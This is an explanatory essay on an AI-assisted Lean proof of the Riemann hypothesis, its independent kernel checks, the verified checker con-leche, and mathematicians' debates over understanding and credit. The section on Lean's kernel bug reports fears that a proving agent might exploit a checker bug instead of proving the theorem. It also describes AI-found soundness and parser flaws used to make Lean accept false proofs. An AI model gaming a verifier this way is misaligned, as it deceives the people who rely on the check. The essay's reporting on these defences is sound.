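| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | accepted the export in just over three minutes on 64 threads |

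The export is 62 gigabytes of plain data, which a checker can read without running the proof's tactics. Tactics are programs that run when Lean code is compiled, and they could in principle tamper with the result.

The joint statement slightly overstated the evidence. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier wrote that this run still had no verdict the next morning. The gap was small, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted a shorter version of the proof on 26 November, which closed the gap for at least that version.

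Alpöge's code proves four more theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes with a particular last digit, for example, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes. The proof doesn't cover the much larger families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

Within two days, someone had combined the result with an earlier formal proof to get Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum of a number's divisors for every number above 5,040. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, slightly more than its bound of about 19,237. Combining the two proofs didn't require understanding either of them.

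### The bug in Lean's kernel

The volunteers ran so many checkers because four months earlier Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had made with the help of AI. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have proved both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. de Moura writes that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

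Users of Lean can define new kinds of data, and one definition can refer to another and pass it information. When the kernel unpacked such a definition, it dropped any information that the definition it referred to never used, without checking that the information made sense. The false proof had a meaningless expression there. Nanoda did check that information, but a different bug in an older version made it accept this expression. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

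Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the lesson is about design. Lean stores each proof as an object so that a second program can check it, and this requires a more complicated kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

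His criticism is fair for the Collatz proof as Kumar published it, but an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected that proof. After the bug became public, a security-focused AI system from OpenAI found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one. Stored proofs also let strangers check the Riemann proof without running Alpöge's code.

People had found very few such bugs before 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says AI made them more worrying because models had become very good at finding bugs, and because some people feared that an agent told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug instead. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. But no one had read the 17 million lines, and the volunteers wanted more assurance than that. Some of the Riemann code also skips Lean's first layer of checks, so the kernel was its only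 safeguard.

### A checker that someone has proved correct

Breitner, who works on Lean, started on the problem in July, during a summer break. His first idea was a checker that would justify every step in a simpler logic based on set theory. He described the idea to Claude on 30 July, and after a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. But it had to build and keep track of so many extra justifications that it was too slow to be useful, and he abandoned it.

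A better solution was to prove once, for every possible input, that the checker never accepts a false proof. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, using a method Carneiro had developed. In Lean, a proof is an object and the theorem it proves is that object's type. The correctness proof matches every type with a set, and every object of that type with a member of the set. Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, this matching holds for all of them. False is matched with the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't have accepted a proof of False.

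This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz proof and, provided that set theory is consistent, a flaw in Lean's logic itself. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. According to de Moura, con-leche checks Mathlib with about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

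The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the Riemann proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. It neither accepted nor rejected the proof, and the volunteers used a newer version.

Users still have to trust the compiler and the basic software that every Lean program runs on. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a flaw in the part of that software that cuts up text. He found the flaw with an AI model and used it to make Lean accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem, although the kernel itself was sound. The flaw affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge's proof compiles. It therefore helped that nanoda is written in Rust rather than Lean, and that Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean. Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the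 translation, con-ron, follows the same method, because the same flaw is unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

Claude helped write the proof and wrote one of its checkers, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. Anyone who distrusts Claude's involvement can download the export and check it with the official kernel and nanoda, which people wrote independently of Claude. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory for the full comparison.

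### Three results on one day

Terence Tao calls a proof "digested" once people have turned it into something they understand. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results from 20 November by how fully their proofs had been digested. AI played a large part in all three, and each has a formal proof in Lean.

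- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed in a finite time even when no outside force acts on it. They wrote a proof that people can read.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. This settles the case that OpenAI's September theorem had left open. The paper is readable in a technical sense and its strategy is clear, but it needs more work.
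- The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. From a first look, Tao thought that it drew on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

Experts had expected the Navier–Stokes strategy to work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close by. The same idea shows that 2 has a square root between 1.414 and 1.415, because the square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more. A reader who knows this much has a fair idea of why the theorem is true and could ask sensible questions about the details. Lean gives equally good reasons to believe all three theorems, so Tao's ranking measures something that Lean does not check.

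The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians critical of AI companies, objected to the Riemann release on the day it came out. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The next day's checks resolved the doubt about correctness as far as could reasonably be expected, since human referees don't offer full certainty either.

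The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Alpöge put his name to the proof and promised to write it up, and Tao was glad there was a human author to talk to. But Alpöge admitted he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. The association also accused AI companies of using such milestones for publicity. Alpöge made his announcement one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut and denied that the two were connected.

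The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, set out to prove the generalized hypothesis. According to Torres, Vakil had planned to wait another year, and Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo may be able to repair them. Months of expert reading had left those problems in place, while it took one day to establish that the Lean proof, which nobody had read, was correct.

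### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately began to map and shrink the code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only about 6.6% of the code, and that much of the rest builds established theory that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. The 6.6% alone came to more than a million lines, so the team must have shortened the argument itself as well as the background. The new proof is about half as long as the formal proof of the odd-order theorem, although Gonthier's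 team had no library like Mathlib to build on.

Alpöge had expected short arguments to follow fairly quickly, and this one took five days. Jay estimates that a written version would now fit in fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming as many lines per page as in the 250,000-page draft. At the odd-order theorem's 160 lines a page, it would take fewer than 500. Both figures are guesses, because Sernau's team wrote this version to be as short as possible. The team also posted a longer version for readers, with about 300,000 lines of code and a guide to its structure.

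Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has made the most detailed attempt so far to explain the proof on paper. He wrote it with three AI systems and posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. His draft covers only the zeta function and derives the hypothesis mainly from one inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. An upper bound can be enough because a zero off the critical line would make such a sum too large at some points and too small at others. The draft reduces this inequality to thirteen simpler claims stated in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright.

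Like the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis is on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of prize problems. On 4 December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the announcement as a moment of enormous historic significance. The institute acknowledged that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but said that their principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. It sees value in not hurrying. The Lean community had settled correctness within a day. Understanding will take at least until people prove Rubinstein's thirteen claims in a form they can follow.

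## The arguments over whether scale changes the nature of the work

Terence Tao divides the work on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis into the stages of generation (finding a proof), verification (checking it), and digestion (turning it into something people understand). Mathematicians who found proofs by hand did much of the checking and understanding along the way, so the stages rarely happened far apart. For the Riemann hypothesis, generation took about six weeks and verification took a day, but digestion has barely begun.

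### Which stage holds mathematics back

In March 2026 Tao saw verification as the bottleneck. He compared AI to the car, which was faster than earlier transport but clogged roads meant for people and horses, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Soon after OpenAI released GPT 5.5, Tao wrote that verification and digestion were both falling behind. A website that tracks Paul Erdős's problems then had nearly twenty claimed solutions that nobody had assessed, up from one or two at a time in the past.

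The Riemann proof suggests a stronger claim, that only digestion now limits progress. This is true of theorems with a short formal statement and a Lean proof, but not of mathematics as a whole. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, so experts still have to check them. AI systems also often fail to find proofs. Tao notes in the slides for his lecture *Math 2.0* (2026) that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing.

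In September, Tao (2026) also wrote that promising problems are now the scarce resource, a shortage that his three stages leave out. Mathematicians need to know which problems are hard and which are within reach, because the promising ones lie in between, and he wrote that AI has flattened these differences in many areas. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, as happened with the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing their best research ideas with each other, which would reverse centuries of open science.

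### The argument that only the amount has changed

Some people think that AI does more of what mathematicians and their machines have always done. Their argument has four steps:

- Proving a theorem has always meant searching for steps and checking them, whether a person, the Logic Theorist or an AI agent does it.
- Faster machines search and check more, and so produce more theorems.
- People still choose which statements are worth proving, and still have to understand the results.
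- So the work is the same, and there is more of it.

The proof of the Robbins conjecture supports this view. In 1996 people chose the statement, a program found the proof, another program checked it, and mathematicians learned little from the proof. The Riemann proof fits nearly the same description. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also expects some tasks to stay with people. Tao (2026) quotes the Academy's list in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, including identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, judging whether AI results are reliable, and developing understanding.

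Key ideas are the weakest item on the list. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas and do far more than carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. The autumn's results support him. Claude suggested the long chain of lifts in the Riemann proof, and Dana Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If machines can produce ideas like these, they may also get better than people at spotting good questions.

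In the best reply, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that people decide what is worthwhile in mathematics because that depends on what matters to them. He thinks AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but that people are the reference point rather than a competitor for AI to overtake. This argument doesn't depend on people being better at anything. Even if an AI proposed better questions than any mathematician, people would still have to decide whether they cared about the answers.

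People could keep that authority and still have very little else to do, so Braverman's reply protects much less than the Academy's list. It also does not restore the old connection between finding a proof and understanding it, which Braverman himself thinks has broken. Proving a hard theorem used to bring a research direction and a claim to significance with it, but mathematicians now have to argue for both separately.

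### The argument that proofs have come apart from understanding

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Many mathematicians have returned to the essay this year. One of them is Andrew Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, a doctoral student in Bonn, who wants to redefine "mathematician" to mean someone who works on that understanding. Combined with what AI can now do, Thurston's view leads to the conclusion that the work has changed in kind:

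- The purpose of mathematics is to improve people's understanding.
- Until recently, nobody could prove a hard theorem without understanding a great deal, and often inventing new concepts. A new theorem was therefore good evidence of new understanding.
- An AI can now prove a hard theorem without anyone understanding more than before.
- So proving theorems no longer does the job it used to do, and the theorems people have proved no longer measure what they have contributed.

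Peter Scholze has given an example involving elliptic curves, the kind of equation Wiles studied. The rank of such a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, and mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank 29, they explained the geometry behind it. The recent curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Kevin Buzzard quotes Scholze as saying, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

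The mathematician David Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, applies the argument to careers. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he describes a paper of his own whose main theorem took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was finding the definitions that made the theorem easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to solve a well-known conjecture about symmetry groups, which made his reputation.

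Bessis uses the term "theorem economy" for a system in which mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but got jobs and prizes only for theorems. G. H. Hardy wrote that explaining mathematics was "work for second-rate minds". Rewarding theorems was fair enough as long as proving a hard one almost always required a new concept. An AI can now prove hard theorems without a new concept. Bessis thinks this is often easy because the literature holds many undiscovered solutions that only require combining two known results. A mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, whereas a language model can train on the whole literature.

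The strongest objection is that long before AI, mathematicians had proofs that didn't help them understand why a theorem was true. The proofs of the four colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture gave them little such understanding. People can also write proofs that others can't follow, and Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has had little influence for that reason. Thurston caused a milder version of this problem. Early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other people left the subject although plenty of good questions remained. He later blamed himself for writing papers that few people had the background to read, and on his next large project he spent much more time teaching others the ideas.

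These cases weaken the claim that a proof used to guarantee understanding, but the argument only needs proofs to have been a good sign of it. Mochizuki and Thurston could at least answer questions. In the transcript *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao predicts solutions that nobody understands well enough to give a talk on, so that a problem is solved without advancing its field. Proofs can remain a good sign of understanding if there are a few exceptions, but not if there are hundreds, so here the amount of AI mathematics changes the nature of the work.

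Critics on social media have a different complaint, that mathematicians started to praise understanding only when machines began to beat them at proofs. Thurston's essay is 32 years old, so the idea isn't new. But Buzzard concedes that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. The critics are therefore right that the profession rewarded hard proofs, but wrong that its members only recently came to value understanding. Braverman sees no reason for the rewards to stay fixed, since nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold the day someone discovered how to make it.

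In the spring Bessis imagined a company proving the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean within a year. He warned that mathematicians would look like sore losers whatever they said afterwards, and urged them to say it beforehand. The actual proof came that November and was more than eight times as long.

### Who owns the tools

The number theorist Michael Harris worries more about AI companies than about AI proofs. In a mid-2026 essay in Boston Review, he describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which a result counts only if its discoverer shares it freely. He also sees it as one of the last kinds of unalienated labour, work that people do because they like it and without handing the results over to an employer. He argues that AI companies threaten both because they keep their methods secret and plan to sell intelligence the way a utility sells electricity.

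Harris's example is an email that offered professors in his department between $185 and $400 an hour to help train an AI model to read research papers. The company would own the results. Harris compares the professors' work to that of people who label images for less than $2 an hour, since neither group owns or controls what it helps to make.

But the companies have given their proofs away. Anyone can download the Riemann proof, check it with free software and rewrite it, and volunteers began doing so at once. With a subscription to a leading model, a mathematician at a small college can also attempt problems that used to require well-connected colleagues.

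Harris can answer that giving away proofs is different from sharing the means of producing them. Tao complains that the companies don't disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions, so outsiders can't learn what is hard for the systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* that Tao said on a podcast in November that the companies regard proofs as a by-product of training, a "pile of toxic waste" that they tidy up as little as possible. On 29 September the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians that includes three Fields medallists, asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to pay for work on understanding the results. A week later OpenAI released its 722 papers and promised to fund workshops on the main ones, which met only the second request.

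Harris's argument depends on who pays for the tools, not on any limit to what AI can do, so better AI would not easily refute it. He mentions useful projects that run on public money, and one that used a hundred-line program on a laptop. A publicly funded system as strong as the companies' would address much of his complaint, but nobody has built one yet.

### The argument that it depends on what mathematicians do

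Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that mathematicians can decide to value something other than solving open problems. He says that what they prize has changed several times. In sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs by beating rivals in public equation-solving contests, and people remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi more for organizing known results than for new ones. Communities of mathematicians made these choices, and universities still mostly defer to their judgment.

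Barak rejects a proposal by the mathematician Weinreich that departments should oppose AI completely and give more credit to papers that avoid it. He asks whether such a paper could cite a result that used AI. The question has become harder to avoid since November, because every paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis now depends on an AI's proof.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can and that mathematicians should "own it". He also warned that their jobs were in danger, because many of them are employed to teach courses that engineering and business students need, and AI can already do the homework. He took little comfort from the survival of professional chess players, since no country requires every child to study chess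 from kindergarten through high school.

By October 2026 AI was routinely solving publishable problems. Avigad's *The Future of Mathematics*, posted on 5 October, advised attempting harder problems and thinking bigger thoughts. His example of a bigger thought is Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, which introduced the general idea of curved space and became essential to Einstein's theory of gravity decades later. Training by trial and error rewards a system when an attempt succeeds, and no such reward could have reflected the lecture's value in time. Avigad also wrote that AI had so far solved problems by combining available techniques, but the next day OpenAI released the Unique Games proof, which included a new construction. His point about Riemann's lecture is more durable because it concerns how anyone could tell that an idea was good.

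The sphere-packing project is the best evidence against the view that mathematicians' choices will determine the outcome. As Avigad recommends, its members accepted AI-written code, revised it to their own standards, and enjoyed experimenting with the tools. But Math Inc., which had contributed openly in November 2025, then finished the proof in secret. When a company can do this without asking a project's members, their choices about how to use AI matter less.

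In the history Barak recounts, the Italian contestants kept their formulas secret, including the solution of the cubic equation, because solutions earned them jobs. Tao fears that mathematicians will now hide promising problems for much the same reason.

A partial reply is that mathematicians still control what they reward, even if they can't control the companies. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling explanation should earn the kind of academic credit that a new proof does. The company that announced the first proof would then no longer get all the credit, and cleaning up that proof would be worth a young mathematician's time.

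### Can machines do the digesting?

If AI can digest proofs, people lose one of the tasks supposedly left to them, and the gap between proof and understanding may close by itself.

In the spring Bessis judged that AI had almost no ability to turn a formal proof into mathematics that others could build on. Eight months later, AI had helped people shorten the Riemann proof, reduce the hypothesis to simpler claims and write a clearer version of the Unique Games proof. So AI can already do much of this work, and it has improved quickly. But these are separate cases, and no one measured what readers learned from them. Short code can also be as hard to follow as long code.

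Henry Cohn, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, gives two reasons for doubt in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are also often messy and poorly motivated, even when they contain important ideas, and can be extremely unpleasant to read. People's first drafts have the same faults, but mathematicians try to fix them.

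This reason may not last. Training a model to explain is harder than training it to prove, because no program can reject a dull explanation the way Lean rejects a wrong proof. But one imperfect substitute would be to score an explanation by how quickly a weaker AI turns it into a formal proof. That would reward clear steps, but not explaining why anyone would think of them.

Cohn's other reason would hold even if an AI could explain mathematics perfectly. On this view, nobody understands anything deeply by passively receiving it, which is why mathematics courses set problems and doctoral students write dissertations. A whole field also has to absorb a discovery before it becomes useful, which takes many people a great deal of effort.

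Barak is more hopeful, and the two views are compatible. He argues that people have always coped with complexity by inventing abstractions, and that undergraduates now learn in a few terms the quantum mechanics that brilliant people took many years to create. He expects AI to compress its findings in the same way, even if readers no longer follow every step. Good explanations could therefore help readers digest results far faster, though readers would still have to do some of the work. Whether that is enough depends on how fast new results arrive. Sahai expects all mathematicians to experience being unable to keep up, as some of his fellow students did when they gave up on research.

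People may also lose the skill of digesting proofs if machines solve all the problems they would have practised on. Harris cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which relying too much on AI agents can eventually destroy all human knowledge. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but Cohn's account of learning is a reason to take the mechanism seriously.

### What conferences and employers have done

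Theoretical computer science has moved first, perhaps because its main conferences choose their papers every year. The programme committee of STOC, one of the two leading conferences, describes experimental rules for 2027 in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The committee's reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, submissions are public and name their authors, and an author of each paper must record a video explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

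The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each. In November the public list for 2027 had 1,665, despite the limit. If each paper needs three reviews, that is about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The doubling supports those who say that the amount has changed, but it doesn't measure how many of the papers AI wrote. The videos are better evidence of a change in kind, because a committee wouldn't need them if it trusted a correct proof to show that its author understood it. The rules allow AI but make a person responsible for the result, which fits Barak's view that communities can choose what to reward.

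Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that some theory faculty are urging hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The proposal puts no limit on older papers, so its supporters apparently still trust those as a measure of ability and think newer ones have lost much of their value as evidence. This applies Bessis's argument to hiring, though so far it is only a recommendation.

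FOCS, the other leading conference, is asking researchers how it should adapt. Braverman's essay appeared alongside an invitation to fill in its survey.

The Leiden Declaration covers mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists began it at a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025 and published it in mid-2026. Harris, who took part, describes it as the first code of ethics for AI and mathematics. Its authors ranged from people who avoid AI entirely to people who work with AI companies. They compromised on what to ask of the industry, but all agreed that mathematicians should not help develop technology for war, oppression or mass surveillance.

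The declaration affirms that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI, as Avigad and Barak hold. It also warns, as Harris does, that the industry's involvement threatens the autonomy of mathematics. *Science* called the declaration a cry for help, while Harris considers it optimistic. Collas (2026), a mathematician in France, quotes its seventh recommendation, which makes mathematicians responsible for explaining AI-assisted results to the public. Mathematicians can follow that recommendation on their own, but the declaration can't make companies consult them before solving the problems they work on.
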